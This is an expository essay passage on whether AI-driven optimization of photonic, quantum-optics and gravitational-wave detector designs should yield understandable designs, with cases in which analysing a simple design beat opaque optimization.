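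*The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (Lalanne and Miller, 2026) describes a case in which later researchers found the mechanism. In 2003 a team made a tiny light trap by leaving three holes out of a regular pattern in a slab. Shifting the hole at each end of the gap made the trap hold light ten times as long. The team attributed this to the light fading more gently at the edges, so that less of it escaped from the slab. But light fades gently at the edges of every good trap, so this didn't explain how shifting the holes made the light fade more gently.

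A 2004 analysis modeled the trap as two mirrors with light bouncing between them, and found two reasons it held light longer. The light traveled about half as fast, which doubled the time it stayed in the trap, and the shifted holes smoothed its passage into the mirrors, which reduced leakage at the ends. Engineers can use both effects in other traps, including ones without holes.

### Is prediction enough?

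Lalanne and Miller worry that such explanations are becoming rarer. They call design "black-squared" when it combines an opaque optimizer, often a neural network, with an opaque simulator. The simulator may predict a device's behavior accurately without showing what causes it. Designers who rely on both may not know whether a device tolerates imperfections, how close it comes to the physical limit, or how that limit changes with size. They also miss principles that would help with the next device.

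One proposed remedy is "intelligent simulation", which looks for a few physical quantities that control a device's behavior while still calculating that behavior accurately. Its proponents point to the 1970s, when slow computers forced researchers studying optical gratings to calculate the resonances explicitly. They would also like neural networks to express what they have learned in a few such quantities, but leave open whether software can find these quantities automatically.

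Lalanne and Miller compare the opposing view to "shut up and calculate", a well-known attitude to quantum physics. NASA's antenna, which worked without anyone explaining its bends, is a good argument for this view. Engineers can also fix some problems by changing the objective. Pira and colleagues acknowledge that they could have scored their devices at several wavelengths, although this would have taken more computing.

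Even researchers who value explanations have reasons to use opaque tools. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, including Krenn and Adhikari, use neural networks to reduce their dependence on slow simulators.

Lalanne and Miller's best evidence that understanding improves designs comes from a layer for augmented-reality glasses. The layer had to scatter the display's light arriving from many angles and let all other light through. Topology optimization produced layers that worked for light up to 12° from straight on. A much simpler structure with two adjustable numbers worked up to 45°, but it scattered too much other light and scored worse. The researchers saw that this unwanted scattering resembled reflection from a thin film, so they added an antireflection coating. The simple design then beat the optimized ones on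 every measure.

The optimizer could not have found this solution, because a coating was not among its options. The engineers got the idea of a coating from analyzing the simple design, which is a reply to defenders of prediction who might say they should have included it as an option. Still, this is a single case, from a study that Miller co-wrote and that the essay lists as in preparation. Lalanne and Miller themselves expect human insight to add the most value "at least for a few years".

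### What readable designs cost

Another approach is to make the search produce something readable. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a language model to write short Python programs that lay out quantum experiments. One program covers a family of experiments, just as a few lines of code can draw a polygon with any number of sides. A physicist can read the program's loop to see which part of the experiment repeats as the number of photons grows.

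The model solved 6 of 20 families, including two with no previously known general solution. For another six, its programs worked for the three examples it was given but not for larger experiments. Searching for a general program fails more often than an ordinary search for a single small experiment, which can be quick. But the computing needed for an ordinary search grows extremely fast with the number of photons, while a correct program works for any size.

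Simplifying a finished design can reduce its performance. One of the three gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn's team explained was meant to observe the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity. Since the volume of space a detector can observe grows with the cube of its sensitivity, the simplified version would cover only an eighth as much. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* says that simplified designs can keep most of the improvement, but this detector did not when measured by the volume it could observe.

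Choosing a simple form before or during the search can sacrifice less performance. The V-shaped starting point improved Pira and colleagues' devices. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in mathematics, where Google DeepMind's FunSearch program wrote code to construct large sets of points. The researchers read the code, noticed a symmetry, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and soon found much larger sets. Researchers are more likely to publish such successes than failures, so these examples may understate how much performance is usually lost.

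None of these projects included a term for readability in the objective function. An engineer could optimize for it by subtracting a penalty for each part, or by treating performance and simplicity as two conflicting goals, like the brake's mass and stopping time. The second method would show how much performance is lost at each level of simplicity. Krenn's team already plots each detector's improvement against its number of adjustable parameters, but that number is only a proxy for readability. Even after simplification, the team found the neutron-star detector the least intuitive of the three they explained.
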